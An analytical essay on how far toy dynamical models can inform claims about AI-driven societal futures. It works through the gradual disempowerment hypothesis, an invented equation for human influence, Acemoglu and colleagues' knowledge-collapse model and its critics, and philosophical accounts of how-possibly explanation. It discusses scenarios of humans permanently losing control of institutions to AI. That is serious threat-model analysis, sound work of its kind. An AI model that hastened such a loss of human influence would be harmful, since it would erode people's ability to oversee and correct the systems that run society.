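# What Stylized Dynamical Models Can Establish About AI-Driven Societal Futures

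## How a small model can describe a society's future

A dynamical model is a rule, usually a set of equations, for how some quantities change from their present values. Ecologists use such models for lakes and fish stocks, and epidemiologists use them for the spread of disease. In a stylized model, or toy model, the modeller deliberately includes only a few causes. Since 2025 researchers have written stylized dynamical models of what artificial intelligence might do to people and their institutions, and several of these models settle into a state of human decline. For example, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) uses three linked equations to describe how human reasoning could weaken or improve when people hand part of their thinking to generative AI.

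The broader worry behind such work is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its institutions, without a sudden takeover.

### The gradual disempowerment hypothesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the hypothesis its name. The paper starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures today mostly produce things people want, though nothing inherent in markets or governments guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But the paper argues that much of the steering is unintended. The systems cannot run without human work and thought, so whoever runs them has to keep people fed, schooled and reasonably willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

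AI could end the economy's dependence on people. In the United States, labour has received around 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. Workers spend their wages, which gives firms a reason to make what workers want. If AI does the work more cheaply, households would lose those wages. Managers would also hand decisions to AI, because a company that insists on human review is slower than a rival that has dropped it. When earlier machines took over narrow jobs such as weaving or arithmetic, people moved into more complex work. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could do the same once AI can do nearly all cognitive work.

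Governments depend on citizens for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for officials who apply the law with some judgment. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue as a partial precedent, because rulers who do not need to tax their citizens have less need to listen to them. Automated security forces would remove another check, since a human officer can refuse an order. Culture also depends on people to carry it. An ideology that ruined its followers used to disappear along with them, which roughly limited how harmful it could become. If AI systems can write, spread and select ideas among themselves, that limit no longer holds.

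Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can worsen each other's problems as readily as they can correct them. The state can restrain companies, and public opinion can restrain the state. But a company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, and the laws and attitudes it obtains make further replacement easier. Even a well-meant correction can move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, households can buy things again. But they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes, so their income lasts only as long as the state's goodwill.

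The paper argues that the loss would be permanent because people would have to recover their influence with the tools they had lost: wages to withhold, taxes to refuse, a police force made up of fellow citizens. Any firm or country that turned back alone would also fall behind its competitors. Past regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually fell because they ran on human labour, but an automated regime might not. Owning the machines might not protect people either, even though the owners would collect the profits. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, and still mostly missed out on the new wealth. Duvenaud also conceded that he had no decisive argument that people would fail to keep some small income forever.

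That concession fairly reflects how firm the argument is. In the same conversation, for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud said that AI strengthens the pressures that push societies toward outcomes nobody wants, but also helps people see what is happening and coordinate, and that it is not clear which effect will dominate. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related objection that in these scenarios every feedback makes matters worse, and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and thinks this could slow, reverse or split the path. The objection is only partly right, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and give reasons why it might fail or backfire. But they do not estimate how strong the resistance is compared with the pressure,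 and the outcome depends on that comparison.

The hypothesis that Kulveit and colleagues describe predicts permanent, structural disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real use of AI assistants, distinguishes this from "situational" disempowerment, which happens to a person in dealings with an assistant. The situational kind might contribute to the structural kind if teams of people and assistants whose output drifts from human values outcompete people working alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines survivors as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. A low score on a scale of human agency from 0 to 1 captures only the loss. Judging whether people could regain influence requires knowing how agency can change over time, which equations can help describe.

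### One equation for human influence

The following example is made up for illustration. Its numbers come from no data, and Kulveit and colleagues did not propose it. Let h be the human share of influence over how a society runs, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it), and let it change according to

dh/dt = h²/(0.16 + h²) − e·h

The left side, dh/dt, is the speed at which human influence h changes, positive when influence is growing and negative when it is shrinking. The first term on the right represents people using their offices, money and skills to keep the influence they have and win back more. It follows an S-shaped curve, equal to about 0.06 when h is 0.1, 0.5 when h is 0.4, and 0.8 when h is 0.8. A little influence therefore achieves almost nothing, but the return then rises steeply and later levels off. The second term is the erosion by AI, which removes influence in proportion to how much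 is left, at a rate e.

The model describes how h changes over time, so h is a state variable. Numbers that the modeller fixes, such as e and the 0.16, are parameters.

The influence equation is adapted from a minimal ecosystem model by Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001) in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*. Their model describes an unwanted property, such as the nutrients that make a lake cloudy, which decays at a constant rate and renews itself along an S-shaped curve known as a Hill function. The influence equation omits the model's constant inflow from outside, and the quantity that renews itself is desirable. Jolakoski and colleagues also use Hill functions, to describe the machine's effect on human abilities.

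Working out where such a model leads means first finding its rest points, the values at which change stops, and then checking whether a small push away from each one dies out or grows. The Santa Fe Institute's *Building dynamic system models*, a textbook chapter, teaches the same method. When e = 1, one rest point is h = 0, where both terms are zero. For nonzero h, dividing the equation by h leaves h = 0.16 + h², so the other rest points are 0.2 and 0.8.

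At h = 0.9 the speed is about −0.06, so influence falls toward 0.8. At h = 0.5 it is about +0.11, so influence rises toward 0.8. This makes 0.8 an attractor, a state that the model approaches from nearby starting points and returns to after small disturbances. Zero is also an attractor. At h = 0.1 the speed is −0.04, so influence falls toward 0. The rest point at 0.2 is the threshold between the starting values that lead to one attractor and those that lead to the other. A society that starts at exactly 0.2 stays there, but one that starts at 0.21 rises to 0.8 and one that starts at 0.19 falls to 0. Bistability means having two attractors under the same parameters, so that the starting point decides the outcome.

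Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, picture this as a ball in a landscape. The attractors are valleys, the threshold is the hilltop between them, and a change in outside conditions reshapes the landscape.

In the influence model, the outside condition is e. Suppose e rises slowly as AI becomes better at the jobs through which people exert influence. For any e above zero, h has equilibria at 0 and wherever e·h² − h + 0.16e = 0.

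| Erosion rate e | Threshold | Upper attractor | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1.10 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1.30 | none | none | none |

(Below e = 0.86 or so the upper attractor would pass 1. A share cannot do that, so one has to read it there as full human influence.)

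As e increases, the upper attractor falls and the threshold rises until they merge at h = 0.4 when e = 1.25. For any larger e, the only attractor is h = 0. The value e = 1.25 is a bifurcation, a parameter value at which an attractor appears, disappears or loses stability. As e rises to 1.25, influence settles at gradually lower levels, but any further increase makes it fall to zero.

The last column of the table matters because a society can also cross the threshold without any further rise in e. At e = 1, a shock such as a war or an emergency decree that hands ministries over to automated systems would have to cut human influence from 0.8 to below 0.2 before the model tipped. At e = 1.2, a fall from 0.53 to just under 0.3 is enough. Ecologists call the distance between the current state and the threshold resilience. Scheffer and Carpenter note that resilience can shrink while the state hardly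 changes, so an observer who watches only the state may see little warning. The influence model gives more warning, since h drops noticeably as e rises.

### Why lowering the erosion rate does not bring influence back

If the model again starts at e = 1 and h = 0.8 and e jumps to 1.3, human influence falls quickly at first, then very slowly around 0.4, where the attractor used to be. It reaches 0.2 after about 13.7 units of model time, though the example doesn't specify whether a unit is a month or a decade. If lawmakers return e to 1 before influence reaches 0.2, it recovers to 0.8, but if they act a little later, it still falls to zero even though e is back at its starting value. If e jumps to 1.5 instead, they have only about 4.3 units to act.

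A society that acts late must reduce e well below its old value, and the longer it waits, the further e must fall. Influence grows again from a given h only if e is less than h/(0.16 + h²). This threshold is 0.59 at h = 0.1, 0.31 at h = 0.05, and about 0.06 at h = 0.01, where recovery would require removing nearly all of AI's erosion. At h = 0, no reduction helps, because the equation has no term that creates influence where there is none.

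This difference between the way there and the way back is called hysteresis, and it also occurs in shallow lakes. Too much fertiliser can turn them from clear to cloudy fairly abruptly, and Scheffer and colleagues report that the water clears again only at nutrient levels substantially lower than those at which the plants collapsed. They also report whole-lake experiments in which a strong temporary reduction in the number of fish returned some lakes to a lasting clear state, provided the nutrient level was not too high. The equivalent in the influence model is to leave e at 1 and raise h directly above 0.2, for instance through a law that returns a large block of decisions to human officials. Once h is above that threshold, it rises to 0.8 on its own.

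The small equation therefore reproduces much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe in prose. The decline comes in steps, there is no takeover, and after a certain point the old conditions no longer restore the old state. The equation also has a threshold, and they list identifying the "key thresholds or tipping points" beyond which human influence is critically compromised as a research priority. But the value of 1.25 comes from the equation, not from data. Nobody has measured e for any country, and it is not obvious how anyone would measure h. A single share also leaves out how influence is distributed among people. A society in which a handful of owners give all the orders and one in which millions of voters do could both have h = 0.8. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes the same gap in its own scale of human agency.

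### From the equation to the world

Philosophers of science call the part of the world that a model represents its target system, or target (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Models in Science*). The target of the influence equation would be actual societies as they adopt AI. Everything in the table above is certain because it is algebra, but more algebra cannot establish whether any of it holds for those societies.

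A how-possibly explanation describes how an outcome could come about, while a how-actually explanation describes how it did or does come about and gives evidence that the named causes are at work. The influence equation is at best a how-possibly explanation, and philosophers disagree about how much such explanations can teach. It shows how disempowerment could become permanent. If influence reinforces itself along an S-shaped curve, and AI erodes it in proportion to its current level, then a modest rise in erosion can cause a loss that restoring the old conditions does not reverse. A how-actually explanation would need evidence for both assumptions from countries or companies where AI has already taken over human roles.

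In ecology, the idea that an ecosystem can flip between two stable states came from theoretical models, and other scientists strongly criticised the first experimental examples. Scheffer and colleagues observe that such shifts seemed easier to demonstrate in models than in the real world, but by 2001 they thought recent studies had made a strong case for them in several important ecosystems, including lakes. Lakes are numerous and researchers can experiment on them, but similar evidence would be harder to get for the world economy, because there is only one and no one can rerun it.

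Suppose a researcher writes a few equations about people and AI, and the equations settle into a state in which people have lost their influence. What have we learned about the real future of a society, and how much should it count in decisions about AI?

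## The modellers' case: equations show a mechanism and its conditions

People who build such models argue that writing a worry about AI as equations makes it more useful, because the writer has to state every assumption and anyone can then work out what follows and when the bad outcome fails to appear. They don't usually offer the models as forecasts. One such model, in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), starts from the common worry that people may stop learning if AI answers everybody's questions.

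This is hard to assess in words alone. If each person gets better answers than before, who loses? If the answers got worse, why wouldn't people go back to learning? Studies of individual users can't settle it either. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that AI helps customer service agents, and that people who write with ChatGPT remember less of their own arguments. Neither finding shows what happens to a profession's common knowledge when every member learns a little less, because that loss falls on other people at a later time. Detecting that loss takes a theory of how one person's learning reaches the next person.

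### What the model assumes

In each period of the model, a new cohort of people arrives. Each person has a task that requires two estimates. One concerns general knowledge, such as how a disease works or how stock markets behave, and has the same right answer for everyone. The other concerns the person's own context, such as this patient's symptoms or how much risk this investor can bear. An estimate is right if it is within one unit of the truth.

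The stock of general knowledge, X, is the precision of the community's estimate, meaning one divided by the variance of its error. Y is the precision of a person's estimate about their own case. The function G turns precision into the chance of being right. It starts at zero and climbs toward 1, with smaller and smaller gains. In slightly simplified notation, and leaving out a constant, a person can expect the payoff

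U = a·G(X) + b·G(X)·G(Y) − e^α/α

The first term is the value of general knowledge alone, and the second is the extra value of getting both answers right. The last is the cost of learning effort, e, which stood for erosion in the influence equation. The exponent α, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply the cost rises with effort.

Acemoglu and colleagues deliberately leave a term for G(Y) alone out of the equation, and their first numbered assumption is that knowledge of one's own case creates no value without general knowledge. For example, a doctor may observe a patient's symptoms but not understand the disease. Economists call such inputs complements because each makes the other more valuable. The assumption may be too strong, since a patient who gets the right prescription from a machine can recover even if no one understands why. But the paper states the assumption explicitly, so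 a critic can find it and change it.

Effort produces two things at once. A doctor who works through a hard case learns about that patient, and also leaves behind a little understanding that other doctors can use. The private part raises Y:

Y = Y₀ + λe + τ

Here Y₀ is what the person knows without trying, λ is how much a unit of effort teaches, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice about the person's own case. Advice and effort enter the sum side by side, so the AI can replace effort. The public part of what people learn goes into X. Each contribution is too small to benefit the person who makes it, so people ignore it when they decide how hard to work. They raise their effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings them privately:

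b·λ·G(X)·g(Y) = e^(α−1)

where g is the slope of G. The left side grows with X, so people learn more when there is more general knowledge to build on. It shrinks as τ rises, because G flattens out and a person with good advice gains little from studying the case as well.

### When shared knowledge collapses

The community's knowledge then changes from one cohort to the next according to

1/X′ = 1/(X + μIe) + Σ²

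X′ is the stock that the next cohort inherits, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and μ is how much a unit of effort adds to the pool. Σ² measures how far the truth drifts between periods, as new diseases and new financial instruments appear. 1/X is the variance of the community's error, and the drift adds Σ² to it every period, so the stock can never exceed 1/Σ².

Effort depends on the stock of general knowledge, X, so the next stock depends only on the present one. The model therefore has a single state variable, like the influence equation. X = 0 is always a rest point, because learning has no return in a community without general knowledge, so nobody learns. Whether this rest point is an attractor depends on the elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α−1). When the return to learning falls by 1 percent, people cut their effort by about ε percent.

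Suppose X is already small and falls to a quarter of its value. The chance of a right general answer then halves, because G behaves like a square root near zero. The return to effort also halves, so effort falls to a quarter if ε is 2, but to one thirty-second if ε is 5. The effort needed to hold the stock of knowledge steady falls to a sixteenth, because near zero it is proportional to X². People therefore still do more than enough for knowledge to recover if ε is 2, but too little to stop it falling further if ε is 5. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the threshold is ε = 4, whatever the other parameters are.

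Nobody would have found that number by discussing the worry in words. The drastic form of the worry is wrong if ε is below 4, because a society that starts with any general knowledge then settles at one positive level of it. More accurate AI lowers that level but does not create a trap.

If ε is above 4, zero is an attractor. While the AI's accuracy is below a critical value, there is also a high-knowledge attractor, and a threshold separates the two. As accuracy improves, the high attractor and the threshold merge, as they do in the influence equation, and beyond the critical value knowledge declines toward zero from every starting point. For some parameter values the critical accuracy is zero, so knowledge would collapse even without AI. The decline takes time. Even if everyone stopped learning, the stock would fall from its maximum to half in one period and to a tenth after nine periods.

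Here the two attractors result from people's decisions about how hard to study, whereas in the influence equation the modeller simply chose an S-shaped curve. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) stresses the same feature of its own model, contrasting its collapse point with "a threshold imposed after the fact". But an elasticity above 4 is a demanding condition, because it means that if the return to learning falls by 10 percent, people do over a third less of it.

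### Why better advice can leave people worse off

The model is theoretical, and Acemoglu and colleagues don't fit it to any profession. The table below shows the long-run outcome for a society that starts with plenty of knowledge, using invented values in their equations. A million people pool what they learn, ε is 5, general knowledge is worth nothing alone (a = 0, b = 1), Y₀, λ and μ are all 1, and Σ² is 0.25.

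| AI accuracy τ | General answer right | Answer about own case right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 68% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 78% | 74% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 83% | 77% |
| 1.25 | 84% | 87% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 61% | 89% | 54% |
| 1.6 | 0% | 89% | 0% |

Effort reduces the payoff so little at these values that the last column is practically the person's payoff. Advice helps at first, because a community near its maximum can lose some general knowledge with little effect. As accuracy rises, the gains in the third column shrink and each further loss of general knowledge does more harm. The best accuracy is about 0.9. At about 1.52 the high attractor disappears, and the society moves toward a state in which people have excellent advice but too little general knowledge to use it.

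Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this hump is general, given a mild condition on how much people know about their own case without effort. Welfare rises until accuracy reaches some level, which may be zero, and falls after that. This does not require elastic effort. When ε is below 4, welfare still falls eventually and tends to zero as accuracy grows without limit, but the decline can start at a much higher accuracy. With ε = 2 and the other invented values unchanged, people at τ = 1.6 still get the general answer right 95 percent of the time and both answers right 85 percent of the time.

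More pooling, by contrast, always raises welfare. If more people share what they learn, the same effort adds more to the stock, and the larger stock makes learning more rewarding. Yet pooling offers little protection against very accurate AI, because the critical accuracy rises only with the logarithm of I when the pool is very large.

### A moratorium, then a cap

Acemoglu and colleagues derive a policy from this, in which a regulator "garbles" the AI's advice, adding noise to cap its accuracy. They prove that when ε is above 4, the best such policy has two phases. The regulator first suppresses personal advice entirely, so that people have to learn for themselves and rebuild the common stock of knowledge. Then it allows advice again, up to the accuracy that maximises long-run welfare.

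The result holds only if the society's knowledge is still above the threshold that would apply with no AI, because below that even a complete ban would not bring it back. If the stock is high enough to begin with, the moratorium is unnecessary. With the table's invented values and a cap at 0.9, the threshold is about X = 0.002, where people get the general answer right less than 4 percent of the time, so only a society that had already lost nearly all its knowledge would need the moratorium.

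A larger difficulty with the moratorium is that the proof ranks policies by average welfare over an endless future. A transition of any finite length therefore does not affect the ranking, even if patients go without good advice for thirty years. This standard can identify the best long-run outcome, but a government can't use it to judge whether the ban is worth the harm to the people who live through it.

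In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a long appraisal of the model, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) doubt that anyone could carry out the policy. No developer gains by making its own product worse, and a country that did so alone would give its rivals an advantage. A common cap would require international agreement on a quantity that is hard to define and harder to verify. They concede that individual professions might manage it, since some already restrict the form that advice may take. They prefer to strengthen the bodies that pool and check human knowledge, such as universities, professional associations and open repositories. The model supports this approach, and a government can build such institutions without waiting for an international agreement.

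### What the critics dispute

Kallel and El Louadi's main complaint is that all the results depend on the elasticity of effort, which is not measured in the original paper. Physicians, lawyers and engineers keep learning even when a machine answers well, because licences, liability and reputation oblige them to. Where people learn only to get a task done and nobody checks, effort may be much more elastic. A single elasticity, ε, for the whole economy hides these differences. Acemoglu and colleagues partly agree, noting that minimum years of medical training make effort less elastic.

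Measuring ε will be awkward. Kallel and El Louadi propose to track public contributions as teams and firms adopt AI assistants at different times. They concede that this would capture visible contributions in the short run, not the parameter in the theory. They don't discuss a second mismatch: their sketch of the model defines elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, but the threshold of 4 applies to the response of effort to its private return. A steep drop in contributions after a rollout would therefore not show that ε exceeds 4.

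In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let public knowledge grow with effort raised to a power β, which changes the condition for a trap to ε > 4/β. The elasticity ε must then exceed 8 if β is 0.5, but only 2 if β is 2. A researcher who wanted to know whether programming or radiology could collapse would therefore need both ε and β for that field.

Another objection is that the basic model gives AI no way to create general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi call this the model's most empirically vulnerable assumption and point to AlphaFold, whose protein structure predictions are available to every biologist. AI might also help a clinician turn a difficult case into a published report, which would increase how much each hour of human effort adds to general knowledge.

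Robbins makes a related objection in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, an essay responding to the model. Each cohort in the model consists of identical people who make one choice about effort and are gone by the next period, whereas real generations overlap. Robbins borrows from evolutionary anthropology the idea that humans live long past childbearing age because grandmothers helped dependents survive. Experienced people in a profession play a similar role. They pass on and correct knowledge because they care about their apprentices and their own standing, so AI advice doesn't remove their reason to make the effort.

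In the equations both objections come to the same thing, an inflow z that does not depend on how hard ordinary people study:

1/X′ = 1/(X + μIe + z) + Σ²

Acemoglu and colleagues analyse this equation themselves, with z as the knowledge that AI generates in fields where machines can check the results, such as games and formal proofs. Robbins acknowledges that the grandmothers are "a demographic and institutional version of the same mathematical object". For any z above zero, X = 0 is no longer a rest point, so total collapse cannot happen. But a state of low knowledge can remain, and more accurate advice still lowers the stock of knowledge.

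The invented values illustrate how much a small z could matter. Suppose three people in every thousand kept learning as hard as everyone did before AI. At τ = 1.6, where the original equations lead to zero, people would then get the general answer right 86 percent of the time and both answers right 77 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent without AI. But this result assumes a pool of a million people. With the same share in a pool of 10,000, people would get the general answer right only 37 percent of the time. Robbins's elders will also need successors. Today's senior practitioners learned their trade before AI advice existed, but those of 2060 are novices now, learning with that advice available.

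The paper's reply is incomplete for AI-made knowledge because it holds z constant as advice improves. An AI that gives better advice will probably also discover more. In Kallel and El Louadi's version, the machine's contribution can grow with its accuracy, so better AI could raise the stock of knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues come closer to this in an extension where better AI also pools human knowledge more effectively. They prove that knowledge still shrinks toward zero as accuracy grows without limit, provided the pooling improves slowly enough. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, studies an AI that does the pooling itself. In that model, the outcome depends on how fast the AI updates.

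Kallel and El Louadi also attribute to the model a loop that its equations don't contain, in which a loss of human knowledge makes the AI's advice less accurate. They call the eventual decline of that advice the model's most distinctive prediction. Acemoglu and colleagues write in their introduction that AI depends on human discovery, but τ, the accuracy of AI advice, is constant in their equations. Adding the loop might soften the collapse, because people study harder when advice gets worse. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026), which models such a loop, predicts that AI's displacement of workers partly reverses as its data deteriorate.

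### What the popular versions left out

Within days of the paper's release, Kallel and El Louadi report, people on social media were writing that AI would mathematically guarantee the destruction of human knowledge. They also cited Acemoglu's Nobel Prize, which he shared in 2024 for work on institutions and prosperity. In the theorem, total collapse requires an elasticity above 4, and also either AI above the critical accuracy or a society already below the threshold. 潮新闻's *AI给人类世界带来了什么，听听诺奖得主怎么说* (2026), a Chinese news article, omits the elasticity condition and has society slide into collapse once every trade relies on AI as doctors might. It also reports that AI could make people more stupid. In the model, people's ability doesn't change, and they learn less because they gain less from learning.

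The Frontair View's *The Nobel Laureate Wrote What We Already Knew*, a blog post that describes itself as AI-written, is the most instructive case because it claims to have reached the same model "without the equations". It says that general knowledge vanishes while "individual decision quality stays high", so nobody notices. These two claims are incompatible, but it takes the equations to see that. In the model, G(X) multiplies every gain, so decisions become worthless when general knowledge is gone. Decisions could stay good only if knowledge of one's own case had some value by itself. But then people would have a reason to learn even at X = 0, and their learning would add to the common stock, so general knowledge could fall very low but could not vanish.

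The economist Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, blames AI that shares knowledge without friction for weakening the incentive to retrace how people arrived at it. In the paper Fetzer discusses, however, easier sharing of general knowledge makes people learn more, and the harm comes from personal advice. The phrase "knowledge collapse" adds to the confusion because it has an older meaning. Peterson (2025), in *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse*, used it for a narrowing of what people know as they rely on AI output that clusters around the most typical views. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) also warns that chatbots expose people to a smaller range of knowledge than a basic web search does. That study does not test whether people put less effort into learning or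 whether the common stock of knowledge shrinks.

Even the authors' own research centre, the MIT Stone Center, simplified the findings in its 2026 summary for policymakers, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* The summary is careful about elasticity and notes that AI erodes knowledge without eliminating it in professions with mandatory training. Yet it also states that, in general, "a two-phase policy is necessary", starting with a temporary moratorium on agentic AI. The proposition behind that advice applies only when effort is highly elastic, and even then a society with enough knowledge can skip the moratorium.

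## The view that toy models show what is possible

Acemoglu and colleagues did not fit their model to any profession, so nobody can use it to find out whether medicine or programming is losing its common knowledge. Many philosophers of science think such a model can still teach us about the world by giving a how-possibly explanation, an account of how an outcome could come about. They count understanding this as knowledge, even if nobody knows whether the outcome will occur. But "could" has several senses, and a model that shows an outcome is possible in one sense may not show that it is possible in another.

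### A catch at a twenty-foot fence

The term comes from the philosophy of history. In the mid-twentieth century, Carl Hempel argued that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and the circumstances, so that anyone who knew both could have predicted it. Dray (1957) replied in *Explaining Why and Explaining How* with a baseball example. A radio announcer reports that a long ball is about to hit high up on the fence, and then that the centre fielder has caught it. Listeners who know the fence is twenty feet high are baffled. Spectators could tell them that the scorekeeper has a platform at the back of the field, and that the fielder ran up its ladder.

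The listeners thought the catch could not have happened, and learning about the ladder removes their reason for thinking so. Dray calls this explaining how-possibly. The listeners still learn nothing about the fielder's motives or how often fielders make such catches. Explaining why-necessarily means showing someone who thinks an event need not have happened that it had to. In Dray's view, a how-possibly explanation can be complete, because anyone who goes on to ask what made the catch inevitable is asking a different question.

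Showing that something is possible is not enough to explain how it is possible. *How to Explain How-Possibly* treats this distinction as a requirement for any good account of how-possibly explanations. For example, listeners who trust an announcer's report of a catch already know that the catch was possible, since it happened, but they may still not know how it was possible.

For people who can't see how a society could lose its influence without a takeover, the influence equation offers a possible mechanism, much as the ladder in Dray's story explains how the catch was possible. But Dray's ladder existed and the catch had happened, whereas the modeller invented this mechanism and nobody has observed a permanent loss of human influence.

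### Finished and unfinished explanations

Biologists often explain how a trait could have evolved before they can show how it did. *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology* (Pearson, 2018) traces a long argument about whether such accounts are explanations in their own right or only early drafts.

The philosopher Robert Brandon regarded how-possibly explanations as incomplete. He listed what a complete explanation of an adaptation would need: evidence that selection acted on the trait, an ecological reason why it did, evidence that offspring inherit the trait, information about how the population is divided and how genes move through it, and knowledge of which form of the trait came first. An account with only some of these explains how the trait could have arisen. David Resnik agreed that such accounts are incomplete, but valued them because they give researchers an agenda.

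Patrick Forber took a position closer to Dray's. He calls how-possibly explanations local if they concern particular populations and global if they do not. A global explanation is meant only to show that an outcome is consistent with a stated set of assumptions, so it is complete once the modeller has shown this. In *Understanding With Models*, Verreault-Julien calls a how-possibly explanation "Hempel-type" if it is a how-actually explanation that still lacks confirmation, and "Dray-type" if it is a separate kind of explanation.

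The influence equation is a complete global explanation by Forber's standard, but barely the start of an explanation by Brandon's, because no evidence supports any of its parts. The two verdicts are compatible because they answer different questions. The completeness of the algebra is not evidence about any actual country.

### Schelling's coins

Philosophers most often return to a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971 and later turned into a game with coins. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden 2000) describes the game. A player scatters pennies and dimes over a board of 64 squares, leaving some squares empty. The two kinds of coin stand for any two groups whose members can tell each other apart, such as black and white residents of a city. A coin counts as content if at least a third of its neighbours, on the eight squares around it, are of its own kind. The player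 moves each discontented coin to the nearest empty square where it would be content, and continues until every coin is content.

The coins strongly tend to end up in separate blocks of pennies and dimes. Sugden repeated the exercise on a computer and got the same result.

The coins' preferences don't require this. If pennies and dimes alternated like the colours of a chessboard, every coin would be satisfied: a coin in the middle would have four of its own kind among eight neighbours, one at the edge two out of five, and one in the corner one out of three. In a random arrangement with equal numbers of each kind, a coin with eight neighbours has about a 14 percent chance of having fewer than three like itself. Such coins move to places where their own kind is more common. Their departure also makes the places they left more uniform, which may push the last few of their kind there below a third,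 so that they leave too.

The chain reaction that produces segregation can start from mild preferences, but not from arbitrarily mild ones. Sugden writes that segregation emerges at any level of tolerance short of complete indifference, but that can't be right when tolerance is very high. Suppose each coin moves only if it has no neighbours of its own kind. Only about one coin in 256 meets this condition at the start, and when it moves, no other coin loses a neighbour of its own kind. On a well-filled board, the moves stop almost at once and the coins stay mixed.

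Schelling's model challenged the common belief that sharp segregation must come from deliberate policy or strong prejudice, because in the model segregation arises without either. Schelling concluded that such an exercise can discredit a claim that supposedly "stands to reason" by showing that, though it may be true, it does not follow. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, distinguishes five ways of learning from models that describe merely possible processes, and thinks Schelling's model mattered partly because it helped to separate what must be so from what happens to be so. On this view, people learn from a model when it gives them good reason to be less sure that something has to happen, or that it can't.

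### What residential data did to the explanation

Whether mild preferences explain the segregation of Chicago or Detroit is a separate question. The geographer William Clark concluded in 1992 that people's unwillingness to live in areas without a large share of their own race contributed significantly to segregation. Other surveys of American cities in the 1990s also found that people tended to want their own group in the majority, by a small or large margin. So preferences seem to matter, but many people's preferences are stronger than the mild ones that made the model famous.

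The sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton argued in 1993 that housing discrimination was responsible for segregation. Mark Fossett, who thinks preferences can produce segregation, wrote in 2006 that the data needed to separate the effects of preferences and discrimination in real cities "simply do not exist".

We can test a supposed cause by asking what would have happened without it. If nobody had the mild preferences in Schelling's coin model, American cities would very probably still be segregated, because stronger preferences and discrimination would remain. So mild preferences may be able to divide a city even if they did not divide Chicago. Similarly, worn tyres can cause a crash, but a car with worn tyres may crash because the driver fell asleep.

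Sociologists had many segregated cities to study and could ask residents what they wanted, yet decades after Schelling they still could not say how much of the segregation his mechanism produced. This is a sobering precedent for models of AI and society, because modellers of disempowerment have no cases to study.

### Models as credible worlds

Sugden wants more from Schelling's model than a refutation, and asks how a board of coins could support a claim about real cities. The economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market makes the difficulty clearer. In it, sellers know how good their cars are and buyers don't. The cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. If the price is $1,000, only owners who value their car at $1,000 or less will sell, so the average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to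 a buyer, and no buyer will pay $1,000. The same happens at every price, so no cars are sold, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Taken literally, Akerlof's model is wrong about the used-car market, since people do buy used cars. Yet nearly all economists think they can learn something from it about markets in which one side knows more than the other. Sugden argues that we reason from models to the world by induction, just as we reason from some cities to others. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and New York will expect it in Cleveland, and Schelling's checkerboard models support the same inference by serving as additional, imaginary cities.

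According to Sugden, an imaginary city belongs on the list only if it is credible, much as the world of a realistic novel is. Readers of such a novel accept invented events but object when a character does something that such a person never would. Similarly, a model's assumptions should fit together and agree with what we know about how causes work. A modeller who assumes that people calculate brilliantly in one equation and act from habit in the next has probably chosen the assumptions to get a particular result.

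By this standard the model of Acemoglu and colleagues does fairly well. Most readers will recognise its people, who study when it benefits them, even if they doubt that anyone is so sensitive to the rewards of learning. The influence equation is harder to judge because it contains only a share, h, and no people whose behaviour a reader could recognise.

Sugden describes three inferences that a credible model might support. Someone who sees both mild preferences and segregation in a real city may conclude that the preferences cause the segregation. Someone who sees only the segregation may infer the preferences, and someone who sees only the preferences may predict the segregation. Nobody has yet seen disempowerment, so only the third inference, prediction, is available. It requires evidence from outside the model that the causes in the model are already at work.

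### Why a planet is easier than a city

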